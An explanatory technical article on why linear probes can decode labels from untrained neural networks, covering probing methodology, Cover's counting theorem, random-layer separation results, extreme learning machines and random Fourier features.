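# Why probes succeed on untrained networks: the random-feature explanation

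## Probes, untrained networks and the puzzle they pose

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a greyscale photograph, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each. The most common such function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer's outputs for a particular input are its *activations* on that input. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the last layer's output matches the right answers on a large set of examples.

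This procedure doesn't specify what the activations in the middle should mean. A layer in a language model may produce several hundred numbers for a sentence, with no labels showing which of them, if any, encode the verb's tense. Researchers usually find out by training a *linear probe*, a linear classifier or regression that predicts a label, such as the tense, from the activations while the network's weights stay fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once.

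### Training and scoring a probe

The vector h(x) contains the activations that one layer produces on input x. The function that takes x to h(x) is a *feature map*, and the entries of h(x) are its features. Throughout, d is the dimension of the input, D is the number of features (or units) that the probe reads, and N is the number of labelled examples. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has d = 784. The number of available features can be very large. At one point in Inception v3, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio gave the probe a random 1,000 of the 426,320 features.

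For a label with K classes, the probe computes

softmax(W h(x) + b),

where W is a matrix with K rows and D columns, b is a list of K constants, and softmax converts K scores into probabilities that add up to one. Fitting the probe means choosing W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over the examples, p being the probability that the probe gave to the correct class. The problem is convex, so there are no false minima for the search to get stuck in. The researcher also blocks any correction from flowing back into the network. For a numerical label such as age, linear regression takes the place of the classifier, and the usual score is R², the share of the label's variance that the prediction accounts for.

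With two classes, a linear probe is a hyperplane (the D-dimensional counterpart of a line in the plane) that assigns one class to each side. Two labelled sets of points are *linearly separable* if a hyperplane can divide them without error. Whether they are separable depends on the feature map. For example, suppose the four points with coordinates of +1 or −1 are labelled by whether their two coordinates agree. No line in the plane separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1). But if two units compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), their outputs sum to 2 when the coordinates agree and 0 when they differ, so the line where the outputs sum to 1 separates the classes.

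*Training accuracy* is the share of correct predictions on the N examples used to fit the probe. *Held-out accuracy* is the share on examples not used to fit it. With enough features relative to the number of examples, a hyperplane can separate almost any assignment of labels, even a random one. Cover's counting theorem makes this precise. Perfect training accuracy may therefore mean only that D is large. A label is *decodable* if a specified kind of probe predicts it on held-out examples.

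Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, tested networks for brain scans in the usual way, fitting the probe on 70% of the people, testing it on the other 30%, and rescaling accuracy so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But results from a single split can be misleading. On one split, pretrained networks beat an untrained one by at least 0.05 in five of 30 comparisons covering age, sex and diagnosis at several depths, but in only one of the 30 when the scores were averaged over 50 splits.

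### Why a high score looks like learning

Researchers usually take a classifier's success to mean that the network has learned information relevant to the label, as Belinkov (2021) writes in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method in language research. Some of the researchers Belinkov quotes took a successful probe for tense to mean that the network was "storing readable tense information", while others took a failed probe to mean that the property was missing.

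A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so if it succeeds on a layer's activations and fails on the raw input, the layers in between must have made the label easier to predict linearly. They cannot have added information about the label, by the data processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio take as their starting point. In ResNet-50, a network already trained to sort images into a thousand categories, their probes' error fell almost steadily from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 deep in the network. Training pushes the last layer towards activations that a linear classifier can read, so it was natural to credit training for the probes' success.

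Language models supplied more striking cases. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes OthelloGPT, a network trained on records of moves in the board game Othello. Probes for telling black discs from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. Relabelling the discs as "mine" and "yours" raised accuracy to 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Other probes in the survey recover the latitude and longitude of places, or the release dates of books, from a language model's activations. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers that used the phrase in 2025, compared with two in 2022, and a substantial share of the work they classified assumes the hypothesis to justify linear tools such as probes.

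### The MNIST result

An *untrained network* is one whose weights are still at their random starting values. Every ordinary training run begins with one, so it is readily available to probe, and Alain and Bengio did so almost in passing. They used a network that classified images from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. It had two convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights across the image, followed by two fully connected layers, the last of which output the classification. They attached probes before and after every convolution, nonlinear function and pooling step (pooling shrinks the image by summarising small patches), and trained each probe to classify the digits too. To limit overfitting, they used 10,000 validation images to decide when to stop training the probes early, and they reported the error on test images.

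Before the network was trained, a linear classifier's test error fell from 8% near the pixels to 2% further along the chain of random layers. Guessing would give an error of about 90%, so the classifier already did fairly well near the pixels, and the untrained layers removed three-quarters of its remaining errors. After training, the error fell at every layer, with one small exception.

The largest gain in the untrained network came at the first ReLU, which makes sense because a convolution on its own is linear. Its outputs are weighted sums of pixels, and a linear probe on those outputs only computes another weighted sum of pixels, which a probe on the pixels could also do. Random weights start to help only once a nonlinearity follows them.

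Alain and Bengio were not greatly surprised, and pointed to earlier work on the usefulness of random projections. Their result also comes from a single small network on an easy dataset. Even before training, a convolutional network has local filters and pooling, which its designers chose because they suit images. Even so, a researcher who saw only the 2% figure could not have told that the network was untrained.

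Language researchers saw the same result. Several studies in Belinkov's review trained probes on randomized versions of their networks and found that random features held a significant amount of decodable information. More recently, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) showed that a simple probe could tell positive from negative film reviews with better than trivial accuracy, using 300 sentences and a copy of the language model BERT with fully random weights.

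### Decodable, created by training, used

Researchers cite high probe scores in support of three different claims:

- The label is decodable: a stated kind of probe predicts it from the activations on held-out examples.
- Training created the decodable structure: the probe succeeds, or succeeds better, because of what training did to the weights.
- The network uses the structure: its own output depends on it.

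A probe's held-out accuracy is direct evidence only of whether information can be decoded from a representation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a high score this way and advises researchers to run the same probe on random representations for comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classes a stronger reading of the score as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim it is supposed to support.

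To find out whether training created the structure, one needs to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. In Rahbar's brain-scan networks, the probe predicted the site where a scan came from, which reflects differences in scanners, settings and the people each centre recruited. It scored 0.948 on a network pretrained on about 41,000 scans, far higher than for any clinical label, and 0.956 on an untrained copy. For a subset of the same people, a probe on the raw image, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points, scored 0.95 without any network. A label may be decodable because of training, because the architecture preserves it, or because it was already easy to decode from the input, as site was here.

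A match between trained and untrained scores does not mean that training did nothing. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, probed a network that builds molecules step by step from available ingredients. A linear probe for drug-likeness reached an R² of 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one. Memorization was not the reason, because probes with shuffled labels fell to chance. Yet only the trained network could generate high-scoring molecules that chemists could make. Whatever it had learned, these probes did not pick it up. (The comparison rests on one random initialization.)

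Sometimes the structure a probe finds comes from different training than the training under study. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task, yet probes still recovered it with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for always guessing the more common class. Much of this accuracy came from the word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. In a separate comparison, probes on the simplest encoder recovered tense with about 84% accuracy when the encoder used those vectors and 60% when it started from random ones.

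To test whether a network uses the information a probe decodes, we have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small networks on strings of nested brackets, where the right closing bracket depends on the most recent one still open. A probe could decode nesting depth, with a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task. Removing the directions the probe had found did not hurt the network's performance on those versions. Blocking the network's attention to the last open bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random link cut it by 0.014. However, when Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors from which the network computes its attention, they found that the depth and distance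 directions help steer it.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap in a full-sized language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study split a probe for true and false statements into smaller features and deleted some of them from the model's activations. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped the output in up to 27% of cases. Deleting equally large sets that mattered only to the probe flipped it in 6%, and deleting random sets flipped it in 1%.

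The fact that a network uses a feature does not imply that training created it, either. Later layers can learn to use the output of an earlier layer that is still close to its random starting point, and the MNIST result suggests that this output would contain plenty of useful information.

### The random-feature explanation

The proposed explanation is that a random layer gives a probe many functions of the input to combine. Each unit applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as ReLU(w·x + c), with w and c drawn at random. Such a function is called a *random feature*. The probe fits a weighted sum of the layer's D random features to the labelled examples. When D is large, these sums cover a wide range of functions, and one of them is probably close to any label that varies smoothly enough with the input. The probe can therefore predict the label even though the untrained layer has not singled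 it out. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) state this as a proposition in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* Suppose that the label belongs to a certain class of well-behaved functions, which depends on the kind of random feature. Then for any error ε and failure probability δ, and for every sufficiently large D, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ over the random weights that some linear readout predicts the label with a mean squared error of at most ε. The proposition gives no figure for D, and Kutluozen and colleagues leave it to experiment whether the hundred to a thousand or so features of a typical layer are enough. It also guarantees only that a good readout exists, without specifying how many examples N a probe needs to find it.

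## How many labellings a hyperplane can separate

For a set of points, Cover's counting theorem gives the exact number of labellings that a hyperplane can separate. Thomas Cover published it in 1965, a year after proving it in a report for the US Air Force, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964). In the report, he traced the geometry back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli. Several engineers had recently used the same result to count separable labellings.

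### The count and its proof

If each of N points receives one of two labels, there are 2^N possible labellings. Let C(N, D) be the number of these labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate when each point has D features. The decision boundary of a linear probe without a constant term is such a hyperplane. To include the constant, we can add a feature that equals 1 for every point, which raises D by one.

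The theorem assumes that the points are in *general position*, which means that every set of D or fewer feature vectors is linearly independent. Then

C(N, D) = 2 × Σ (N−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to D−1,

where (N−1 choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of N−1, and is zero if k is larger than N−1. For N ≤ D the sum covers every k, and the count is 2^N: a hyperplane can separate every labelling.

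The proof, which Orhan (2014) sets out in two pages in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, adds one point at a time. Suppose a hyperplane separates some labelling of the first N points. It puts a new point on one side or the other, so the old labelling extends to at least one separable labelling of N+1 points. The old labelling extends to two if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because tilting that hyperplane slightly can put the new point on either side without changing which side the others are on.

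A labelling of the old points can be extended with either label for the new point only if some hyperplane through the new point produces that labelling. Suppose that weight vectors u and v both classify the old points correctly but put the new point on opposite sides. Some weighted average of u and v gives the new point a score of zero. It still gives every old point the right sign, because u and v agree on those signs, so it defines a separating hyperplane through the new point.

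It remains to count the old labellings that a hyperplane through the new point can separate. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one degree of freedom from the weights, so the problem becomes that of separating N points with D−1 features. The number is C(N, D−1), and therefore

C(N+1, D) = C(N, D) + C(N, D−1).

A single point can take either label, so C(1, D) = 2 for D ≥ 1, while C(N, 0) = 0. Applying the recursion N−1 times expresses C(N, D) as a sum of the starting values C(1, D−k), each multiplied by (N−1 choose k), as in Pascal's triangle. The starting values are 2 for k ≤ D−1 and 0 for larger k, which gives the formula.

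### Four points in the plane

For points in the plane and a line that need not pass through the origin, D is 3: two coordinates and the constant. General position then means that no three points lie on one line. The theorem gives

C(4, 3) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14

separable labellings out of 16. When the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are those that give opposite corners the same label, as in the previous section's example. They are known as the XOR labellings, after the logical operation "one or the other but not both". No line can separate them because the midpoint of one diagonal is also the midpoint of the other. A line with one pair of corners on each side would have to put that shared midpoint on both sides.

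Adding a fourth feature, such as the product x₁x₂ of the coordinates, gives D = 4 and C(4, 4) = 16. The product is +1 at one pair of opposite corners and −1 at the other, so it solves the XOR problem by itself. But any fourth feature that puts the points in general position gives the same count, including one that assigns a random value to each of the four points.

### Two labels per feature

Dividing C(N, D) by 2^N gives the fraction of labellings that are separable. Since 2^N is twice 2^(N−1), the fraction is

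C(N, D) / 2^N = the probability of at most D−1 heads in N−1 tosses of a fair coin.

About half the tosses come up heads, so the fraction of separable labellings is close to 1 when N is well below 2D and close to 0 when N is well above it. At N = 2D the fraction is exactly one half, because 2D−1 tosses are equally likely to give at most D−1 heads or at least D heads.

A typical case is D = 768, the number of features at each layer of the smaller standard version of BERT. Adding a constant term would make it 769, which changes little. With 1,000 examples, the separable fraction differs from 1 by less than 10⁻⁶⁰. It is one half at 1,536 examples, about 5% at 1,600 and about 10⁻²⁵ at 2,000.

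Cover also described the count as a waiting time, in which points arrive one by one with coin-toss labels until no hyperplane can separate them. The number of points fitted before that happens has a mean and a median of 2D. For D = 768, its standard deviation is only about 39. As D grows, the change from almost always separable to almost never separable becomes sharper relative to 2D, so Cover proposed 2D as the natural *separating capacity*. This confirmed J. Koford's conjecture, based on experiments with early learning machines, that such a machine can store two random patterns for each adjustable weight.

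### Real data and general position

Points drawn at random from a smooth distribution that fills the feature space are in general position with probability one, but real data often are not. Two identical sentences in a dataset have identical activations, so no probe can give them different labels. Pixels at the edge of every image may be black, which increases D without increasing the number of labellings a hyperplane can separate. When the points are not in general position, a hyperplane can separate fewer labellings, and the exact number depends on how the points are arranged.

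*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) gives bounds on the number of separable labellings for any set of points. The *rank* r is the number of dimensions the feature vectors span. The *Kruskal rank* s is the largest number such that every set of s feature vectors is linearly independent. The number of separable labellings lies between C(N, s) and C(N, r), so it is exactly C(N, r) when the two ranks are equal. If 768-dimensional feature vectors span only 50 dimensions, and are in general position within those dimensions, the capacity is 100 rather than 1,536.

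The two ReLU units from the XOR example in the previous section illustrate the bounds. Together with the constant feature, they turn the four corners into (1, 2, 0), (1, 0, 2), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). The last two are identical, so s = 1 and r = 3, and the count must lie between 2 and 14. It is 8, because a plane can separate exactly those labellings that give the two merged corners the same label. These 8 include XOR, which is not among the 14 labellings that the raw coordinates allow, so a feature map can make a particular label readable while lowering the total count.

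Much real data lies close to a low-dimensional set. Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*, examined the images of each class in three standard datasets. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each. For most of its classes, about 60 to 120 directions accounted for 99% of the data's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries). For MNIST, whose images have 784 numbers each, it took about 115 to 155 directions.

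When the points lie close to a subspace but not exactly in it, slight noise in the remaining directions is enough to restore general position, and with it Cover's full count, because linear independence doesn't depend on the size of the noise. But a hyperplane that uses this noise to separate the classes passes very near the points, so a small change in the input can put a point on the wrong side.

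Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2020) remarked in *Counting the learnable functions of geometrically structured data* that Cover's approach had proved hard to extend. Häberle and Bölcskei extend the capacity to data on low-dimensional sets by looking for the part of the data that spans the fewest dimensions. Even a small part counts if it has a positive chance of supplying all N points. Their capacity is twice the number of dimensions spanned by the part they find. For vectors with at most s nonzero entries, the capacity is 2s, however long the vectors are. For a curved surface, it can be more than twice the surface's own dimension, because a curved surface can span many dimensions of the space around it.

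### Why the layer must be nonlinear

A linear map into more dimensions cannot raise the count, for the same reason that a convolution without a ReLU cannot help a linear probe. If a matrix A turns the input x into a longer vector Ax, a probe with weights w computes w·(Ax) = (Aᵀw)·x, so every labelling that a hyperplane can separate after the map was separable before it. A random 1,000 × 2 matrix gives each corner of the square a thousand features, but the four feature vectors still span only two dimensions. With a constant term, the count stays at 14 and XOR is still not separable.

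A nonlinearity without mixing may not be enough either. Applying ReLU to each coordinate of the square's corners changes −1 to 0 and leaves 1 alone, which gives the corners of a smaller square with the same XOR problem. The units that solved the problem added the coordinates before applying ReLU. Similarly, Xu and colleagues argue that, in general, neither a linear map nor an entry-by-entry nonlinearity alone can separate data on two linear subspaces (flat sets through the origin, such as lines or planes), but the combination can.

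Cover's theorem applies to such combinations because it makes no assumption about where the D features come from. The separating surface must be linear in its adjustable parameters, but it can have any shape in the input space. For example, a quadratic function of 784 pixels is a weighted sum of (786 choose 2) = 308,505 fixed terms: a constant, the pixels, their squares and their pairwise products. With points in general position, a probe on these terms has a capacity of 617,010 labels. Under the same condition, a probe on D units has a capacity of 2D labels, whether the units are random or trained.

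Within a region of input space where the same units are switched on, a ReLU layer acts as a linear map plus a constant. If all the points fall in one such region, their features span at most d+1 dimensions however many units the layer has, so a probe can't use the extra width to separate them. A probe can reach the full count of C(N, D) only if the points are spread over enough regions.

### Fitting labels and predicting them

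Suppose a researcher labels 1,000 sentences by tossing a coin and trains a probe on 768 activations for each. If the activation vectors are in general position, some hyperplane almost certainly fits all 1,000 labels, so training accuracy can reach 100%. On new sentences with new coin-toss labels, any probe will be right about half the time. This holds equally for trained and untrained networks. Cover's theorem counts the labellings that a hyperplane can fit on the training points, but it doesn't predict held-out accuracy. Researchers therefore use random labels as control tasks for probes.

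Cover also asked whether training labels that a hyperplane has fitted determine the label of a new point. He called the new point *ambiguous* if some separating hyperplanes put it on one side and some on the other. By the argument used in the proof, this happens when a separating hyperplane passes through the new point. For a randomly chosen separable labelling and a hyperplane through the origin, the probability of ambiguity is therefore C(N, D−1) / C(N, D). For large D, this probability is close to 1 up to N = 2D and then falls as 1/(N/D − 1).

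| Examples N, with D = 768 | Fraction of labellings that are separable | Chance that a new point is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 1,536 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 2,000 | about 10⁻²⁵ | 0.62 |
| 3,840 | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 0.25 |

A hyperplane can separate almost none of the possible labellings of 2,000 examples. Even for the labellings it can separate, the training points leave a new point's label undetermined more than half the time. Reducing that probability to 10% takes about 11 examples per feature, or roughly 8,400 examples here.

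Real probes often do much better than these figures suggest, for two reasons that Cover set aside. Points of the same class tend to lie close together, and training methods tend to place the hyperplane in the middle of the gap between classes. A new point near many old ones of the same class will therefore usually fall on the right side, even though some other separating hyperplane would misclassify it. *Curse of dimensionality*, a 37steps blog post on pattern recognition, gives as its main objection to Cover's work that it treats all labellings as equally probable, which real labels never are. The objection is fair if someone uses the count to predict how well a probe will do. It is weaker if the count is used to warn about perfect training scores, since that warning only requires that a meaningless labelling could have scored as well.

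By this count, chance is not a plausible explanation when a probe with 768 features perfectly separates 2,000 examples in general position. The label must then be related to the input, whether or not training contributed to the separation.

The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* is another measure of what a classifier can fit. It is the largest N for which the classifier can label some set of N points in all 2^N ways. For hyperplanes through the origin, it follows from Cover's formula. Since C(D, D) = 2^D, every labelling of D points in general position is possible. Since C(D+1, D) = 2^(D+1) − 2, two labellings of D+1 such points are impossible, as with four points in the plane. The VC dimension is therefore D, half the capacity, and adding a constant term raises it to D+1.

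The two measures differ in more than this factor of two. The VC dimension requires that hyperplanes can separate every labelling of at least one set of points, while the capacity requires that they can separate half the labellings of almost every set. Häberle and Bölcskei note that in general neither measure bounds the other. If the data as a whole span 768 dimensions but one cluster lies in a 50-dimensional subspace, the VC dimension is 768, but the capacity is only 100 because a sample might come entirely from the cluster.

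Unlike Cover's count, VC theory gives guarantees about held-out accuracy. Once N is larger than D, the number of separable labellings grows only as a power of N, while the total number of labellings doubles with each added example. When N is much larger than D, it is therefore unlikely that any hyperplane does well on the training examples and badly on new ones. But the guarantees must hold in the worst case, and they often need far more examples than practical probes have. For example, they guarantee nothing for a probe with 768 features and 1,000 examples. How well a probe on random features predicts new examples depends on the label as well as on D and N.

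### Separating whole sets with random ReLU layers

Cover's theorem concerns a finite number of points. Several groups have proved the stronger result that a random layer makes two whole classes linearly separable, including the points nobody has sampled, provided that every point of one class is at least a distance g from every point of the other. The classes may otherwise have any shape, and each may consist of several pieces.

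*The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues, 2021) proves it for two random ReLU layers with Gaussian weights and uniformly distributed constants. The condition on the first layer's width is mild, but the second layer's width grows exponentially with the complexity of the data. The measure of complexity is the *Gaussian mean width*, which is the average, over random Gaussian vectors, of the vector's largest inner product with any point in the set. The square of this width is proportional to d for a solid ball, but only to r for a ball within an r-dimensional subspace. The exponent contains the squared mean widths multiplied by about the eighth power of λ/g, where λ is the range of the constants and must exceed the radius of the data, so a narrow gap requires a very wide second layer.

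A single layer is enough, as Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022), in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable*, showed. For finite sets their construction has three steps:

1. Each ReLU unit corresponds to a hyperplane in the input space. The unit's output is zero on one side and grows with distance on the other. Rank the N points of both classes from farthest to nearest to the origin. For each point, look for a unit that is on at that point and off at every point of the other class that comes later in the ranking.
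2. Given such a unit for every point, choose the probe's weights one at a time, from the innermost point to the outermost. Each weight has the sign of its point's class and is large enough to outweigh the weights already chosen. Weights chosen later cannot spoil the result, because at this point their units are either off or push towards the correct class.
3. A random unit suits a given point with some probability of at least p. If there are enough random units, it is likely that every point has a suitable one. The rest do no harm, since the probe can give them a weight of zero.

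For data within a distance R of the origin, unit-length random weight vectors and the narrowest allowed range of constants, the theorem requires

D ≥ ln(N/δ) / p, with p = (g²/8R²)^d / (8(d−1)),

where δ is the probability of failure. The width grows only with the logarithm of N but exponentially with d. For example, take 1,000 points with g = R and a 1% chance of failure. In three dimensions the formula requires about 94,000 units. In ten it requires about 890 billion.

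This is far from what finite data need, since by Cover's count 1,000 features in general position are enough for any labelling of 1,000 points. The margin that the theorem guarantees is also extremely small. It shrinks exponentially with the number of points, because each weight has to outweigh all those before it. In the ten-dimensional example it is about 10⁻²²⁰⁸, far too small for a computer to rely on when finding a hyperplane. The theorem is more informative about infinite sets, where N becomes the number of small balls needed to cover the two classes and no count of individual points applies.

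Ghosal and colleagues also give a second bound, in which a quantity k based on the Gaussian mean width replaces d in the exponent. This bound helps when the data occupy a small part of a large space. If the data fill a ball, k is proportional to d, so the bound again grows exponentially in d.

Xu and colleagues, in work first released in 2025, removed the exponential for a particular kind of data. They assume that each class lies in its own r-dimensional linear subspace and that the two subspaces meet only at the origin. No hyperplane through the origin can separate such classes directly, because each class contains −x whenever it contains x. The XOR labelling of the square is the simplest example, with each class on one diagonal. The random layer in the theorem computes squares, (w·x)², instead of ReLUs. With a failure probability of δ, a sufficient width is of the order

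r³ / sin²(θ) × log(r/δ),

where θ is the smallest angle between the subspaces. The input dimension d does not appear.

The proof again constructs the probe directly. The probe gives a unit a weight of +1 if the unit's random vector w has a longer projection onto the first subspace than onto the second, and −1 if the reverse is true. Units with a weight of +1 then respond more strongly, on average, to the first class, and the others to the second. With enough units, random variation becomes too small to reverse the sign of the weighted sum for any point on either subspace.

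For subspaces of about ten dimensions, r³ is about 1,000, which is a realistic layer width. But with K classes, the proof replaces r with (K−1)r, so ten classes of ten dimensions would need a width of about 90³, or 729,000, ignoring constant factors. The theorem also covers only squared units, but in tests on artificial data, ReLU layers reached perfect accuracy at widths that grew similarly with r, though squared units needed noticeably fewer features.

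The theorem shows that some hyperplane separates the two entire subspaces, but training on N points may find a different one that separates only those points, which is the ambiguity that Cover described. The theorem therefore does not imply, as Xu and colleagues suggest, that a probe trained on N points from the subspaces will also classify new points from them perfectly. In their tests on artificial data, with 5,000 training points per class, probes on sufficiently wide layers did classify the test points perfectly.

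Their test on photographs is harder to interpret. They passed 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, and separately 10,000 from Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), through a random layer. In both cases, a linear classifier reached nearly perfect training accuracy at between 2,048 and 4,096 features. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values as Fashion MNIST images, so Xu and colleagues concluded that the required width hardly depends on the input dimension. But both tests used 10,000 examples, and in Cover's count the width needed to fit a set of labels depends on the number of examples, not on the input dimension. At 4,096 features there were only 2.4 examples per feature, not far above the two at which half of all two-class labellings are separable. Held-out accuracy would have helped distinguish the explanations, but they reported only training accuracy for these raw images.

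They also followed hidden layers through training. When the first layer's features were linearly separable at random initialization, they stayed separable even as the weights moved away from their initial values. In such a network, a test for linear separability would give the same result before and after training.

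## Random kitchen sinks and extreme learning machines

A probe that separates its training examples may still misclassify new ones. It tends to predict new examples well when small weights on the features are enough to approximate the labels and the fitting procedure favours small weights. With large weights, a probe can magnify slight differences between examples to fit any labels, even meaningless ones.

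### XOR from one random unit

With coordinates of +1 or −1, the XOR label of a point (x₁, x₂) is the product x₁x₂. A probe that reads the coordinates, a constant and one ReLU unit can reproduce it exactly:

x₁x₂ = 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − x₁ − x₂ − 1.

At (1, 1) the right-hand side is 4 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 1, and at (−1, −1) it is 0 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. At the other two corners the unit outputs 0 and the coordinates cancel, which leaves −1.

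The weights inside this unit look hand-picked, but almost any others would do. At the four corners,

ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) = ½ (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + M ± m x₁x₂),

where M is the larger of |w₁| and |w₂|, m is the smaller, and the sign is plus if w₁ and w₂ have the same sign. Unless one of the weights is zero, the unit's output therefore contains some of the product x₁x₂, and the probe can subtract everything else. To recover the product at full size, it must give the unit a weight of 2/m. For w = (0.8, −0.3) that is about 6.7. For w = (0.8, −0.001) it is 2,000, and an error of 0.001 in the unit's output would then flip the predicted label. With more random units to choose from, the probe can rely on those that contain more of the product and keep its weights moderate.

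### Extreme learning machines

The *extreme learning machine* (ELM) is a training method that leaves the hidden units random. Huang, Zhu and Siew (2006), in *Extreme learning machine*, describe three steps:

1. Draw the weights and the constant of each of the D hidden units at random.
2. Compute the matrix H, whose N rows hold the units' outputs on the N training examples.
3. Set the output weights to β = H⁺T, where T holds the labels and H⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of H.

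The last step gives the least-squares fit, with the smallest weight vector if several fit equally well. An ELM is therefore a least-squares linear probe on an untrained network with one hidden layer.

The main theorem of Huang and colleagues says that when D = N, the inputs are distinct and the activation function is infinitely differentiable, H is invertible with probability one, so N random units can fit N examples exactly, whatever the labels. This is plausible because N equations in N unknowns have a solution unless the equations happen to be dependent. The invertibility of H corresponds to general position in Cover's theorem, but here the labels are numerical.

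As stated, however, the theorem is false. A constant activation function is infinitely differentiable, but it gives every example the same features. Holzmüller (2020), in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, gives a less trivial counterexample, the function that equals e^(−1/x) for positive x and zero otherwise. It is also infinitely differentiable, but all N units may output zero on the same example, and then no weights can fit a nonzero label there. The proof derives infinitely many equations for N − 1 unknowns and wrongly concludes that they must contradict each other. For the exponential function, for example, the equations are all identical because every derivative is the same function.

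Holzmüller also proved a correct version, which holds for random networks of any depth. The activation function must be *analytic*, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series near every point, and must not be a polynomial. Sigmoid, tanh and GELU qualify, but ReLU does not. For example, if four ReLU units without constants have normally distributed weights and are applied to the corners of the XOR square, each unit is off at one end of each diagonal. There is therefore a 15/64 (23%) chance that all four are off at some corner. With 20 units the chance drops to about four in a million, so a moderate surplus of units solves the problem here.

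Perfilieva, Madrid and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Theoretical Framework of the Extreme Learning Machine*, reported an apparently more serious failure, which they presented as a counterexample to the theorem. They trained an ELM with 400 sigmoid units on 400 points with rapidly oscillating labels, and its outputs stayed close to zero however often they redrew the weights. But the sigmoid is analytic, so Holzmüller's result implies that an exact solution exists, and rounding error probably caused the failure. Random sigmoids of a single variable are so similar that only enormous weights could combine them into 400 oscillating values. Perfilieva and colleagues also offer a repaired theorem, but it assumes linearly independent inputs, and a linear probe on such inputs could fit any labels without the hidden units.

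None of these theorems concerns new examples. Huang and colleagues expected good predictions because the pseudoinverse gives the smallest weights among the best fits. In practice, they also used far fewer units than examples. In one test with 5,000 noisy examples of a smooth curve, 20 random units predicted about as accurately as a fully trained network of the same size, and fitting them was 170 times faster.

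### Forerunners and the priority dispute

Random hidden units are nearly as old as neural networks. In the perceptron that Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958, "associator units" with random connections computed binary functions of the image, and training changed only the weights after them. Around 1960, Augusto Gamba and colleagues built a related machine whose units compared the light passing through random masks with a threshold. *Additive function approximation in the brain* (2019) traces the idea through several later revivals, including David Broomhead and David Lowe's 1988 radial basis function networks, whose units respond to an input's distance from randomly chosen centres. Wouter Schmidt, Martin Kraaijveld and Robert Duin published feed-forward networks with random weights in 1992. Yoh-Han Pao and colleagues followed in 1994 with the random vector functional-link network, whose output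 layer receives the raw inputs as well as the random units' outputs, as the probe in the XOR example does.

Wang and Wan (2008), in *Comments on "The Extreme Learning Machine"*, objected that the ELM did not need a new name because Broomhead and Lowe and Pao's group had already proposed its essence. Huang (2008), in *Reply to "Comments on 'The Extreme Learning Machine'"*, answered that their letter contained inaccuracies and contradictions, and he kept defending the distinction in later articles. The critics have the better case on the algorithm itself, which Holzmüller calls "virtually identical" to the 1992 networks of Schmidt and colleagues.

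### Random Fourier features

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2), which is close to 1 for neighbouring inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. Kernel methods predict a new input's label with a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, so neighbouring inputs get similar predictions. These methods scale poorly to large training sets, because N training examples have N² pairwise similarities.

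In 2007, Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, showed how to get nearly the same predictions from a linear fit on random features. Their procedure for a kernel that depends only on the difference x − y is as follows:

1. Sample m frequency vectors ω from the probability distribution p(ω) given by the kernel's Fourier transform. For the Gaussian kernel above, p is the standard normal distribution.
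2. For each ω, compute cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x), and divide both by √m. This gives a vector z(x) of D = 2m features.
3. Fit the weights v by ridge regression, which minimises ‖Zv − y‖² + λ‖v‖². Here Z holds the features of the N examples, y holds their labels, and the penalty λ keeps the weights small.

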